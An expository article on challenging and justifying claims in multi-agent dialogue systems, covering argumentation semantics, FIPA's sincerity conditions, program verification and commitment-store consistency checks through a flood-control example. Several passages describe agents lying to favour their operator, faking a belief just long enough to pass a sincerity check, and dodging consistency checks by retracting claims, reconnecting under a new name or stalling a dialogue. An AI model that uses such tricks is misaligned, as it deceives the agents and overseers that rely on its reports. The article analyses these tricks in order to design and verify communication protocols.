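# Challenging and justifying claims in multi-agent dialogue systems

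## What it means for one agent to challenge another's claim

A multi-agent dialogue system is a group of programs, called agents, that exchange messages under agreed rules to share information, settle disagreements or decide what to do. Each agent decides for itself what to do and say. *Dialogue Games in Multi-Agent Systems* (McBurney and Parsons, 2002) describes a network of water monitors, each in charge of flood control in one part of a region. A monitor collects local data, trades information with its neighbours and can act on its own, for instance by opening a dam sluice to release excess water. Agents can also coordinate through auctions, but bidders normally cannot give reasons for their bids, whereas agents in a dialogue can give their reasons and ask for each other's.

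Suppose agent A in such a network asserts that the river will overtop its bank tonight, and agent B controls a sluice above a town. Opening the sluice would flood farmland, but if A is right, keeping it shut would flood the town. A bases its claim on two premises: the gauge at the bridge is registering a level above the danger mark, and whenever it does, the river overtops its bank the same night. B has maintenance data, which A lacks, showing that the gauge has been stuck since noon, so it may still display a high figure but no longer registers the water level.

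When agent A makes a claim, agent B can ask for A's reasons by questioning or challenging it. A question is a request for reasons that commits B to nothing. A challenge is a demand for reasons, and under some protocols (the rules about who may say what, and when) B must then be ready to defend its own doubt. The Fatio protocol, which McBurney lists in *Protocols of Peter McBurney*, lets agents both question and challenge claims. Usage varies, and Prakken (2006), in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, calls the challenge "why" and keeps "question" for asking whether another participant thinks something is the case.

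Challenging a claim is weaker than denying it. Prakken, following the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, allows three points of view on a proposition: for, against, and critical doubt. If agent A predicts a flood from a gauge reading and agent B shows that the gauge is broken, B's evidence supports doubting the prediction but not believing that the river won't flood.

### Four properties that come apart

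B would like A's claim to be true, consistent with A's other claims, sincere, and supported by reasons. Any one of these can fail while the other three hold. Truth is a property of the claim and means that it matches the world. Consistency is a property of a set of claims, here everything A has asserted, and means that they can all be true together. Sincerity is a property of the speaker and means that it believes what it asserts. A program believes a proposition, roughly, if the proposition is among the data on which it bases its own reasoning and actions. A claim is supported by reasons if the speaker can offer premises, other than the claim itself, from which the claim follows.

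Suppose the gauge jammed at a high reading and the river has since dropped. A believes the reading, has not contradicted any of its other assertions, and can give its two premises on request. But the bank holds, so the only thing wrong with A's claim is that it is false.

Consistency can fail alone in an agent built from parts that never compare results. One module of A works from the gauge and concludes that the river will overtop. Another works from seasonal averages and concludes that it will not, and A passes that forecast to the agent responsible for road closures. A holds both beliefs and has premises for both. That night the river does overtop. The flood claim was true, sincere and supported, yet A's assertions could not all be true together. (Any inconsistent set has at least one false member, so truth survives here for the flood claim only.)

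A claim can be insincere even if everything B can check is in order. Suppose A's best forecast is that the bank will hold, but A's operator wants the farmland watered, so A asserts that there will be a flood. A cites the gauge and the rule, and keeps its public statements consistent. Then an unforecast storm arrives and the river overtops the bank, so the claim turns out to be true although A didn't believe it. Prakken gives a courtroom example of the same gap, in which an accused publicly defends his innocence while knowing that he is guilty.

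A claim can be sincere, consistent and true but still lack support. Suppose a technician types "flood tonight" into A's data by mistake. A asserts it in good faith and without contradiction, and it happens to be true, but when B asks why, A can offer only the claim itself. Formal definitions can still count this as an argument. *What Kind of Argument Are We Going to Have Today?* (Cogan, Parsons and McBurney, 2005) uses a logic in which any proposition is the conclusion of an argument whose only premise is that proposition.

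Some authors use "truthfulness" to mean truth, sincerity or both, which hides the cases above. The distinction matters because a challenge directly addresses only support. B has to infer anything about the other three from the reasons A gives, or from A's failure to give any.

What B or its engineers can find also depends on when they look. Design time is the period before deployment, when engineers can inspect a program, prove things about it or test it. Run time is when the agents are interacting. An inspection at design time might have caught the two modules that never compare results, or the rule that favours the operator, but it could not have revealed that a particular gauge would stick at noon on a given day. At run time B may know that the gauge has stuck, but if another organisation owns A, B will usually see only A's messages, not the code that produced them.

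### Arguments, attacks and acceptability

If a challenge calls for reasons, B needs a standard for judging them. Cogan and colleagues define an argument as a pair (S, p), where p is the conclusion and S is the support, a set of formulas from the agent's knowledge base. S must be consistent, it must entail p, and no smaller part of it may entail p. Without consistency, an agent could "support" any claim, because contradictory premises entail everything in classical logic. The last condition excludes premises that aren't needed to derive p.

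Write *f* for "the river will overtop its bank tonight", *g* for "the gauge is registering a level above the danger mark" and *s* for "the gauge has been stuck since noon". The two agents then have these arguments:

- Flood (A's argument): the premises *g* and *g → f*, with the conclusion *f*.
- Stuck (B's argument): the premises *s* and *s → ¬g*, with the conclusion *¬g*.

Stuck attacks Flood because Stuck's conclusion negates one of Flood's premises. Cogan and colleagues call this undercutting. Prakken follows the philosopher John Pollock in using the word differently. In their sense, someone undercuts an argument by denying that its premises support its conclusion in the circumstances, without disputing the premises themselves. B could have undercut Flood in this sense by granting that the display is high but denying that a high display on a stuck gauge indicates anything.

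*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) provides the general theory of who prevails. It ignores the contents of arguments and represents them as a graph showing which arguments attack which. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if, whenever some argument attacks it, a member of S attacks that attacker.

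The definition refers to a set S, so one still has to choose S. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to S. A cautious reasoner can start with the empty set and apply F repeatedly. In a finite graph, the set eventually stops changing. Dung calls this final set, the least fixed point of F, the grounded extension.

Now put a third argument on the graph. Suppose another agent reports that a technician freed the gauge at six this evening, and write *t* for that report. Call the argument from *t* and *t → ¬s* to *¬s* Repaired. It attacks Stuck, which attacks Flood:

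Repaired → Stuck → Flood

Repaired attacks Stuck, and Stuck attacks Flood. Nothing attacks Repaired, so F(∅) = {Repaired}. Repaired defends Flood against its only attacker, so F({Repaired}) = {Repaired, Flood}. Applying F again adds nothing, so A's argument is accepted and B's is rejected. Without the technician's report, F(∅) = {Stuck} and the process stops there, leaving Flood out.

So an argument can lose its acceptable status and regain it as information arrives. Cogan and colleagues note that an acceptable argument is in some sense proven, but the discovery of a new argument can revoke that status. Before B spoke, A's argument for a flood was acceptable relative to what A knew.

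A challenge can also end in deadlock. After B has stated its premises, A could adopt one of them and reply that the gauge is registering a high level, a stuck gauge would not do so, and therefore the gauge is not stuck. This is a valid argument from *g* and *s → ¬g* to *¬s*, and it attacks Stuck. Stuck attacks it in return, because A's new argument also relies on *g*. If these are the only arguments, each has an attacker, so F(∅) is empty and the cautious reasoner accepts nothing. Dung gives a well-known example of the same deadlock, in which Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker and an anti-pacifist because he is a Republican. Dung also defines preferred extensions, which are the largest conflict-free sets that defend all their members. Here there are two, one for each side, and logic alone gives no basis for choosing between them. Cogan and colleagues start from a system that can rank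 arguments by preference, though they omit the ranking for simplicity. B would need something similar here, such as a rule that maintenance data outweigh the display of the disputed instrument.

Suppose B wins this exchange and the argument Flood is defeated. B has established *¬g*, that the gauge is not registering a high level, but has no argument for *¬f*. Although A no longer has its reason for expecting a flood, the river may still be rising, and B still has to decide about the sluice.

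### Which dialogues centre on challenge

How much an agent can challenge another's claims depends on why they are talking. The usual classification, from Walton and Krabbe (1995), sorts dialogues by their starting situation and the participants' goals. *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) reproduces it.

| Type | Starting situation | Participants' aims | In the flood network |
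|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Persuade the other side | A and B disagree about the coming night |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests, need to cooperate | Get the best deal for oneself | Two districts bargain over who takes the excess water |
| Inquiry | General ignorance | Find a proof or destroy one | Monitors pool data to find out whether a levee is sound |
| Deliberation | Need for action | Influence the decision | Monitors decide which sluice to open |
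| Information-seeking | One party's ignorance | Gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge | B asks A for the level at the bridge |
| Eristic | Antagonism | Strike at the other party and win over onlookers | Two agents trade blame for last year's flood |

Persuasion is the type of dialogue built around challenge, since one party holds a claim that the other doubts or rejects. Challenges are also a regular part of information-seeking and inquiry. Cogan and colleagues write protocols for all three types using the same routine, in which the hearer challenges a claim, the speaker states its support, and the hearer accepts or challenges each premise in turn. In information-seeking, the routine starts when the asker cannot accept the answer, and in inquiry, it starts when one partner cannot accept a step in the joint proof. Cogan and colleagues also describe a dialogue without challenges, called verification,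 in which an agent wants to know only whether another believes something and the exchange ends with the answer.

Walton and Macagno point out that a concession in a negotiation does not assert that a proposition is true, so a challenger may have no truth claim to dispute. Some negotiation protocols still include challenges to the grounds for an offer or a refusal.

Real exchanges mix the types. B might begin by asking A for information, then doubt the gauge and enter a persuasion dialogue; deciding what to do about the sluice then requires deliberation. Prakken mentions this route into persuasion, through a dispute over a source's credibility. Walton and Krabbe never claimed that their list of types was complete, and Walton's later version adds discovery dialogue. More important for the flood case, McBurney and Parsons (2009) warn in *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation* that only participants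 have goals, and that these may differ from the ostensible purpose of the dialogue. An agent can enter a negotiation to delay agreement, or prolong an argument about a gauge until the time for opening the sluice has passed.

### From Hamblin's *Fallacies* to software agents

Aristotle wrote about rule-governed argument, and medieval logicians practised a formal version called the obligation game. The modern work begins with *Fallacies* (1970), by the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin. Jim Mackenzie, who joined Hamblin's seminar in 1968, recalls that the group seldom discussed fallacies. In *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About* (2011), Mackenzie argues that Hamblin used them to illustrate a broader idea, that stubborn questions about logic become tractable when treated as questions about dialogue. Hamblin's rules referred to what participants had said, not to their beliefs or any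 other inner state. Each speaker's statements were kept in a running public record called a commitment store.

Mackenzie's own game, DC, followed in *Question-begging in non-cumulative systems* (1979). It has five kinds of locution, or permitted utterance: statements, questions, withdrawals, demands to resolve an issue, and challenges of the form "Why *s*?" According to Bench-Capon, Dunne and Leng in *Interacting with Knowledge Based Systems Through Dialogue Games*, a challenged speaker may withdraw *s*, offer a statement that the challenger is not also challenging, or ask the challenger to resolve whether *s* follows from things it already accepts. Mackenzie wanted to study question-begging, and the restriction on statements prevents it. The agent with the mistyped belief cannot answer "Why will it flood?" with "Because it will flood".

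In an early application of DC to computing, Bench-Capon and colleagues wrote a program in 1991 that used its rules to manage an argument between a person and a knowledge-based system. Walton and Krabbe's typology appeared four years later, and by 2000 researchers on multi-agent systems were drawing on both. *Modelling dialogues using argumentation*, by Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons, translated DC into a system in which software agents exchange arguments. McBurney and Parsons list the system's four locutions as assert, accept, question and challenge, and note that the agents had no way to retract.

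This approach is still in use. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) keeps Hamblin's commitment stores and assumes that an agent agrees to every statement it does not explicitly challenge. *Elenchus* (2026) uses a language model to challenge a speaker's claims and keep the public record of the replies.

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, ran 192 political debates between people and language models under rules adapted from Prakken's. They ranked the debaters by wins under the rules and, separately, by how persuasive crowdworkers found excerpts of the transcripts. The nine model configurations took the top nine places for persuasiveness but did substantially worse under the formal rules, where the human debaters stayed competitive. The ranking may not last, because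 the models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium) were all well behind the current frontier and the people were 13 computer science undergraduates. A decisive win also meant only that the opponent had conceded or retracted its opening claim, which doesn't show that the winner was right. Still, an agent that sounds convincing to a reader may do less well when an opponent can demand its reasons.

### Four views on relying on another agent's word

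The four main views discussed below differ on when B should act on what A tells it. The first is that engineers should verify A's program before deployment, so that B can count on A to assert only what it believes. The second is that B should disregard A's beliefs and hold A to the public record of what it has asserted and not retracted. The third is that an assertion obliges A to give reasons whenever B demands them, and that B should rely on the claim only if those reasons hold up. The fourth is that the network's designer should set rewards and penalties so that A gains nothing by dishonesty.

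## Building sincerity into the language and verifying the program

Suppose the authority that runs the flood network admits an agent only after engineers have read its program and proved that it never asserts anything it does not believe. When A then tells B that the river will overtop its bank tonight, B can infer that A believes it without gathering evidence or questioning A, which saves time if the water is rising. One proof covers every message the program will ever send, to any listener. It also rules out dishonesty that questioning may miss, such as a rule in A's code for making false claims that favour its operator.

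For this plan to work, the language must define each locution partly by what the speaker believes, and engineers must be able to show that a program obeys the definition. Such definitions came fairly early, from philosophy by way of an industry standard, but proving that programs obey them has been much harder.

### From speech acts to a standard

The philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle argued in the 1960s that speaking is a form of action. Someone who says "I promise", for example, makes a promise by saying it. Searle set out conditions for performing such acts properly. His sincerity condition for an assertion is that the speaker believes it.

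*On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) traces how this idea reached software. In 1979 Philip Cohen and Raymond Perrault reasoned that if utterances are actions, a planning program can treat them like any other action, with preconditions and effects. Opening a sluice, for example, requires that the gate is shut and makes water flow. The preconditions and effects of informing someone concern the beliefs, desires and abilities of the speaker and hearer. Cohen and Hector Levesque later developed a logic of intention, which most researchers in the area used to describe these mental states. In 1994 Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin applied the approach to KQML, the first practical language for agents. Under their definition, an agent that tells another something must believe it and know that the other wants to learn what the first believes.

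The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, then wrote a standard for agents built by different organisations. Its library, which FIPA (2002) issued as the *Communicative Act Library Specification*, defines 22 types of utterance. The basic one for passing on information is *inform*. Agent A may inform agent B that *p* only if:

- A believes *p*;
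- A intends B to come to believe *p*;
- A does not already think that B has a view on *p*.

To put this in symbols, write Bel(A, *p*) for "A believes *p*" and Unc(A, *p*) for "A is unsure about *p* but thinks it more likely than not". The preconditions of *inform* are then

Bel(A, *p*) ∧ ¬Bel(A, Bel(B, *p*) ∨ Bel(B, ¬*p*) ∨ Unc(B, *p*) ∨ Unc(B, ¬*p*))

and the intended effect is Bel(B, *p*). A's intention does not appear in the formula because FIPA covers it with a general rule for all utterances: an agent that intends to perform one also intends its effect.

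The condition about B's view only prevents A from informing B if A already believes that B has a view, so A need not find out what B thinks. FIPA provides other locutions for those cases. A should *confirm* that there will be a flood if it thinks B is unsure, and *disconfirm* it if it thinks B wrongly expects one.

FIPA also states what a listener may conclude. An agent that observes an utterance is entitled to believe that its lasting preconditions hold, so B can infer "A believes *p*" from "A informed me that *p*". This formalizes the argument for not questioning speakers. But FIPA adds that whether B comes to believe *p* depends on its trust in A's sincerity and reliability. Even a perfect proof of sincerity would not show that A is reliable, since A may sincerely report a flood because its gauge is stuck.

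FIPA's logic of belief also assumes that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, never believes a contradiction, and is always right about what it does and does not believe. This rules out the version of A whose two modules never compared results. An engineer would therefore have to establish that each program is consistent before using the rest of the definition.

McBurney and Parsons call a definition of this kind a private semantics, because some of its conditions describe states inside a participant that the others cannot observe. A public semantics uses only conditions that every participant can observe. A private semantics can state exactly what B wants to know about A, but B can't see whether A satisfies those conditions.

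### The conformance problem and a solution based on knowledge

*Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) defines the engineers' task as determining whether a given program respects the defined semantics of a communication language whenever it uses that language. Checking that messages have the right form is trivial. Checking their meaning is harder. It resembles ordinary program verification, with "the sender believes the content" as the specification, but nobody knew how to attribute FIPA-style beliefs and intentions to an arbitrary program, so there was nothing in the code to compare with the specification.

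Wooldridge replaced belief with knowledge, which computer scientists had already defined in a way that applies to any program. He built a small language around this definition as a proof of concept. Its version of *inform* requires the sender to know the content.

The construction starts from a program's local state, which consists of the point the program has reached in its code and the current values of its variables. A global state lists the local states of all the programs in the system, and a run is an endless sequence of global states in which each follows from the previous one by some program's action.

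Two global states are indistinguishable to A if A's local state is the same in both. Other programs may be in different states, but nothing in A reflects the difference. A knows *p* in a given state if *p* is true in every state that A cannot distinguish from it. Strictly, Wooldridge's logic compares moments within a single run, and the proof then has to cover every possible run. Writing K(A, *p*) for "A knows *p*", the rule for *inform* is

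A informs B that *p* → K(A, *p*)

To prove that a program obeys this rule, an engineer first uses standard methods for concurrent programs to derive a formula that describes the possible runs of the whole system. The engineer then shows that the rule follows from that formula. If it does, then in every possible run, A informs B only of things A knows at the time.

Wooldridge illustrates the method with an eight-line program. It sets a variable *x* to 5 and promises not to tell its partner that *x* is greater than 6 until *x* equals 7. It then adds 1 to *x* until *x* exceeds 6, and only then sends the message "*x* is greater than 6". Another line would send "*x* is not 5", but the program skips it. The proof depends mainly on the fact that a program always knows the values of its own variables, because they are part of its local state. When the program sends its message, *x* is 7, so it knows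 that *x* is greater than 6. Wooldridge calls the full proof straightforward but "somewhat lengthy" and omits it. The example is also as favourable as it could be, because the program's messages are only about its own variables.

### A two-state example

An agent that reports on a river is in a harder position. Suppose A has no clock and stores only the latest gauge reading. To apply the definition, engineers must include the river and the gauge in the model, as if they were further programs. Consider two moments in the same day:

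| | Morning | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| River | Above the danger mark | Below the danger mark |
| Gauge | Working | Stuck since noon |
| A's stored reading | High | High |
| A's place in its code | About to report | About to report |

Here *h* means "the river is above the danger mark". *h* is true in the morning and false in the afternoon, but A's local state is the same at both times, so A does not know *h* at either time. A program that sends *h* whenever its reading is high therefore breaks the rule even in the morning, when the message is true. It may send "my stored reading is high", since that is true at both times.

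Now suppose the engineers give A another variable, which records whether the gauge has moved in the past hour. Its value is "yes" in the morning and "no" in the afternoon. A's local states now differ, so in the morning A can rule out the afternoon state. If these are the only two states to consider, A knows *h* in the morning, and a program that sends *h* only when the reading is high and the gauge has moved obeys the rule.

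### How this knowledge differs from belief

A program cannot know anything false in Wooldridge's sense. What A knows is true in every state it cannot distinguish from the actual one, and those states include the actual one. A proof of conformance would therefore assure B that A's messages are true as well as sincere, which is a stronger guarantee than FIPA's definition of *inform* offers.

The guarantee holds only if the model matches the real system. If the engineers assume that gauges never stick, then in the model A knows the river's level from its reading, and they can prove that A obeys the rule. When a real gauge sticks, A will send a false message that the proof had ruled out. If they assume instead that a gauge can stick without A detecting it, the rule lets A inform others only about its readings, not about the river. Forecasts are even harder to allow, because to know that the river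 will overtop tonight, A would need to be in a local state that is always followed by a flood in the model. A definition based on belief avoids this problem, because a sincere agent may report a belief that turns out to be wrong.

Knowledge in this sense also need not play any part in A's reasoning. Wooldridge says that A can know *p* without storing it in an internal database or variable. An outside analyst attributes the knowledge by comparing states. A program that stores a set of premises therefore counts as knowing everything that follows from them, including consequences it could never work out in practice. It could know *h* while its sluice controls run on a seasonal average that implies the opposite. If A then told B that the river was high, it would satisfy the rule without believing the message in the ordinary sense, since it was acting as if the river were not high.

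### Reading beliefs off a program

Knowledge can be attributed to any program, but it fits poorly with what people mean by sincerity. The original objection to FIPA's definition, that there is no agreed way to tell what most programs believe, still stands. Vieira and colleagues give the example of old software wrapped in an agent so that it can exchange FIPA messages. Nobody can prove that its messages are sincere, because nothing defines when the old software believes something.

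One reply is to write agents in languages that define belief. *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues, 2006) describes one such language, MABLE. A MABLE agent has explicit stores of beliefs, desires and intentions, and it believes a proposition if that proposition is in its store of beliefs. These beliefs can be false. If agent A observes the river level and another agent then changes it, A keeps its old belief until it looks again. An engineer can therefore check whether A ever sends a message it does not believe, without counting honest mistakes as insincere.

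Vieira and colleagues take a similar approach with AgentSpeak, an existing language in which an agent's beliefs are a set of simple statements that changes as the agent perceives its surroundings. They use an earlier precise definition of what it means for an AgentSpeak agent to believe, desire or intend something. They focus mainly on the receiver, specifying how its mental state changes when a message arrives. They acknowledge that their results formally apply only to AgentSpeak agents, though the method could be extended to other languages.

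This reply works for new agents if everyone agrees to use a suitable language, but it doesn't work for the wrapped software. It also makes the meaning of "belief" depend on how programmers use the store. MABLE lets a program add beliefs to its store and remove them. A programmer could have A add "flood tonight" just before sending the message and delete it just after, while A bases decisions about its own sluices on other data. The store would contain the required belief when A sent the message. To rule out such simulated sincerity, the engineers would have to show that A also acts on what it stores.

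### What a proof costs

If eight lines of code need a long proof, a flood-control program might need one too long to write by hand. The usual remedy is model checking, in which a tool automatically searches the possible runs of a system for one that violates a stated claim. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) showed how to use it to check conformance, with a variant of MABLE. In the later version, the compiler translates a MABLE system and the claims about it into input for SPIN, a freely available model checker, which then tests the claims.

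Model checking saves labour but limits the kind of program that can be checked. The number of global states grows very quickly because each agent's local states combine with those of every other agent. Ten monitors with a thousand local states each could have up to 10³⁰ global states. The designers of MABLE considered adding objects like those in Java, but dropped the idea because the models would have become too large to check. Wooldridge and colleagues also explain that a MABLE program cannot take outside input as it runs, because current techniques deal with finite, closed systems. They suggest adding the environment to the system as another agent. The result then holds for the river as the engineers programmed it, so a gauge that sticks in a way they did not foresee is again a problem.

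MABLE also suggests an easier approach. Developers using MABLE can write their own precondition for each type of message, and an agent that tries to send one must wait until it believes the precondition is true. If the precondition for *inform* is that the sender believes the content, an agent without that belief cannot send the message. The engineers would not have to prove anything about when each agent sends messages. But they would have to trust the software that runs the agents to enforce the wait, and an agent could still get around the precondition by adding the belief for a moment.

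### Good reasons to be insincere

The approaches described so far aim to exclude all insincere messages. But FIPA concedes in a footnote to its specification that an agent might have reason to be insincere, for example to protect confidential information, and treats such cases as out of scope. McBurney and Parsons also say that enforcing sincerity is not always desirable.

In FIPA's own library, an agent that does not want to disclose whether *p* is true can send a *refuse* message instead of lying. This keeps *inform* sincere but only partly solves the problem, because a refusal can itself reveal the answer. If A refuses only when the answer would be yes, B soon learns that a refusal means yes. To prevent this, A would have to refuse some harmless questions as well, which would make it less useful to other agents.

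Negotiation raises a similar difficulty because, as FIPA observes in a note on accepting proposals, the parties may not fully intend their opening bids. An agent might name one price but be ready to accept another. A language designer could give bids a weaker sincerity condition than assertions, or none. That seems reasonable, since the other side doesn't take an opening bid as a statement of what the bidder would finally accept.

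The other mental conditions can also restrict an honest speaker. McBurney and Parsons point out that the condition about the hearer's view rules out *inform* in authentication, when one agent proves its identity to another, because a password is useful only if the hearer already knows it. Wooldridge's language has a similar problem with questions. An agent may ask whether *p* only if it does not know the answer, so B could not use what it knows about the gauge to test A with a question. This is a serious restriction for an agent that wants to check up on others. The designer could remove it without weakening the requirement that assertions be sincere, so it counts against these particular definitions more than against verification in general.

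### Agents whose code others cannot see

All of these methods require access to the agent's program. FIPA wrote its standard for agents from different organisations, which may have good commercial reasons to keep their code private. FIPA requires any agent that uses *inform* to follow the definition, but an outsider who receives the message cannot tell whether the sender follows it.

The flood authority could inspect each program in confidence and tell the other members which ones had passed. B would then rely on the authority's judgement and on some assurance that the program sending the messages is the one the authority inspected. Each update to A's program would need another inspection. This might be practical in a network with a few dozen known members and an authority that can exclude them. In an open system, where any organisation can connect an agent without asking permission, nobody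 can demand the code. B then sees only A's messages, so it can check only rules about the messages themselves.

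## Judging agents by their public commitments

Agent B does not need A's code if it judges A by a public record of what A has asserted or conceded and not retracted, rather than by what A believes. Once A has told B that the gauge reads high, A must stand by that statement or openly withdraw it, whether or not A ever believed it.

Hamblin's commitment store is a record of this kind. He introduced it because a speaker who must stay consistent needs a list of earlier statements to check each new one against. In a passage that McBurney and Parsons quote, Hamblin calls the store "a kind of persona of beliefs" and adds that it need not match the speaker's real beliefs. The guilty defendant in Prakken's example has "I am innocent" in his store, and the prosecutor can hold him to it without knowing what he believes.

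### Definitions that an observer can check

The computer scientist Munindar Singh argued for a similar approach to software agents. In *Agent Communication Languages* (1998), he noted that agents from different vendors, or even different research projects, still could not communicate with one another. He proposed that designers shift their attention from what each agent represents internally to the social interaction between agents. His main reason, given in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, is that most applications involve independent agents of different designs, and nobody can determine their beliefs and intentions in a uniform way.

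His alternative is a social semantics, a kind of public semantics that defines an utterance by what it publicly commits the speaker to. When A asserts that there will be a flood, A takes on a commitment towards B that there will be one, whatever A's data suggest.

In the lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing*, Singh (2018) calls compliance "impossible under mentalism", meaning under definitions based on mental states. That is too strong for engineers who have the code, as Wooldridge's proof of conformance showed. In *A Protocol for Arguing about Rejections in Negotiation*, Van Veenen and Prakken make the more careful claim that if a protocol refers to an agent's mental state, an outside observer may be unable to verify whether the agent complies. In their protocol, the only precondition for an utterance is that the rules allow it at that point in the dialogue.

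Their update rules are typical of the field. Write CS for the set of claims in A's store:

| A's utterance | A's store afterwards |
|---|---|
| Assert *p* | CS ∪ {*p*} |
| Concede *p*, after B has asserted it | CS ∪ {*p*} |
| Retract *p* | CS − {*p*} |
| Challenge *p* | CS, unchanged |
| Argue for *p* from premises *S* | CS ∪ *S* ∪ {*p*} |

Conceding a claim adds it to A's commitment store, just as asserting it does, so A is answerable for the claims it concedes as well as those it asserts. An argument adds its premises as well as its conclusion, so an observer has more to check each time A explains itself.

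### The consistency check

After each assertion or concession, an observer can test whether the new claim *p* is consistent with A's commitment store CS, meaning that some assignment of "true" and "false" to the elementary statements makes every member of CS ∪ {*p*} true.

McBurney and Parsons mention a simpler rule, under which a participant may not assert *p* and later *¬p* in the same dialogue without first retracting *p*. This rule catches only direct contradictions, and others can take several steps to appear. As before, let *g* mean "the gauge is registering a level above the danger mark" and *f* mean "the river will overtop its bank tonight". Let *r* mean "the river road will stay open tonight". Suppose A tells B about the gauge but never states *f*. B points out that the road runs along the bank, so a flood would close it, and A concedes the point. Later, A asserts *r*.

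| Move | What it adds to A's store | Can the whole store be true? |
|---|---|---|
| A asserts | *g* | Yes |
| A asserts | *g → f* | Yes |
| A concedes | *f → ¬r* | Yes |
| A asserts | *r* | No |

The first inference uses *g* and *g → f* to derive *f*. The second uses *f* and *f → ¬r* to derive *¬r*, which contradicts A's latest claim. Any three of the four claims are consistent, so an observer has to check all four together to find the contradiction.

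The simplest way to run the check is to try every combination of truth values. Three elementary statements have 2³ = 8 combinations, but thirty have more than a billion. This problem is called propositional satisfiability, and Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that it is NP-complete. Every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that a fundamentally faster one exists.

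Many stores are far easier to check than the worst case. The four claims above are Horn clauses, meaning that each is a fact, a rule with a single positive conclusion, or a statement that certain things cannot all hold. A program can check a store of Horn clauses in time proportional to the store's length. Modern solvers can also handle many large problems outside this class. But if agents can make general statements about all gauges or all rivers in full first-order logic, no procedure settles every case. A dependable check therefore requires restricting the language in which agents make claims.

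Designers also have to decide what happens when the check fails. Van Veenen and Prakken forbid the offending move, so A could not assert *r* until it had retracted something else. Mackenzie's game DC instead lets a participant demand that the other resolve the inconsistency. The ban keeps the store usable, but if the software blocks A's message, B never learns that A was about to contradict itself. B may want to know this when deciding how far to rely on A's other claims.

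### What a contradiction shows

B can deduce from the failed check that at least one of the four claims is false, without taking any measurements of its own. If A's store also held two hundred claims about pumps and levees, a solver could pick out an unsatisfiable core, a subset of claims that cannot all be true. Here the core would be the same four claims, but B could not tell from it which of them to reject.

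Any rule for choosing among them needs a basis other than consistency. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, repair contradictory answers from language models by preferring the change that withdraws the fewest earlier claims. Applied to A's store, their rule would remove *r*, the latest claim. This is a sensible way to keep a record tidy, but it does not identify which claim is wrong. If the gauge stuck at noon and the river has since dropped, the road will stay open, and the rule would remove a true claim and keep the false one about the gauge.

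B also doesn't learn whether A lied. A may have lied about the road to keep traffic moving. It may equally be the agent whose two modules never compare results, or it may believe all four claims but not have drawn the two inferences. FIPA's logic assumes that this last case never arises, but real programs can't meet that assumption because checking satisfiability can take too much computation.

Some apparent contradictions involve no false claim. If A reports at noon that the river is high and at six that it is not, both reports can be true, so the store has to record the time each claim is about. An observer can also create a spurious contradiction by adding a fact that A never accepted, such as one taken from an outdated map of the road. B avoided this problem by getting A to concede *f → ¬r* before using it.

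Passing a consistency check does not show that an agent is sincere. Parsons and McBurney, in *Logics of Argumentation for Chance Discovery*, say that others can never fully verify an agent's private beliefs but can at least assess its consistency. They concede that a sufficiently sophisticated agent can always simulate truth-telling. For example, an agent that falsely reports a flood to get farmland watered will pass every time if it keeps its other statements consistent with the lie.

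### Ways around the record

An agent can also pass the check without being consistent, most easily by retracting a claim. For example, A announces a flood, B opens the sluice, and A then withdraws the claim, which removes it from A's store. In *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, a retraction deletes the claim from the speaker's store and, if the group had agreed on it, from a shared store of agreements as well.

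Banning retraction would be worse. If A learned that its gauge had stuck, the consistency rule would prevent it from reporting the fault, because the report would clash with its earlier claim. Van Veenen and Prakken allow A to retract *f* only if its remaining claims do not entail *f*. If A's store contains *g*, *g → f* and *f*, A must also retract either the reading *g* or the rule *g → f*, because together they imply *f*. An observer can test this with the same solver, by checking whether the remaining claims are consistent with *¬f*.

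Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons, in *An Argumentation-based Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, add the condition that an agent may retract a claim only if its argument for that claim has been defeated. This would stop A from dropping a warning merely because it had served its purpose. But the condition refers to A's internal arguments, so B can check it only if the protocol requires A to state what defeated the argument. A simpler safeguard is to keep a permanent log alongside the current store. A can then correct itself, but B can still see that A withdrew the warning ten minutes after the sluice opened.

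Vague claims are harder to judge. "The river may overtop its bank" is compatible with both a flood and a dry night, so almost nothing A says later will contradict it. A speaker can also change the strength of a claim between turns. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark generator for testing language models as judges of conversations, deliberately produces such errors. Its instructions change a "primary factor" to "one of several factors" and require different wording, so a reader can catch the contradiction only by comparing the two turns.

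A protocol can require A to attach a time, a place and a probability to each forecast. One night's outcome cannot refute a 60% chance of a flood, but a checker can still object if A also gives a 60% chance of no flood. Another option, described by McBurney and Parsons, is to provide separate locutions for different degrees of commitment, such as "propose" for something weaker than an assertion. B could then decide to open the sluice only on an assertion. The protocol still has to allow some vagueness, because an agent with poor data would otherwise have to claim more precision than its data support.

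An agent can also spread its contradictions over several dialogues. A tells B that there will be a flood and tells the agent responsible for road closures that there won't be, yet each of the two commitment stores is consistent. Van Veenen and Prakken deal with a small version of this problem. In their example, a buyer rejects a Peugeot because French cars are not safe enough, and the seller disputes the reason. The buyer's commitments in that argument then limit what it may do when the negotiation resumes. The flood authority could go further and keep one store per agent for the whole network. This would end confidentiality, since B would learn what A tells everyone else. The method also works only if A can't get an empty store by reconnecting under a new name.

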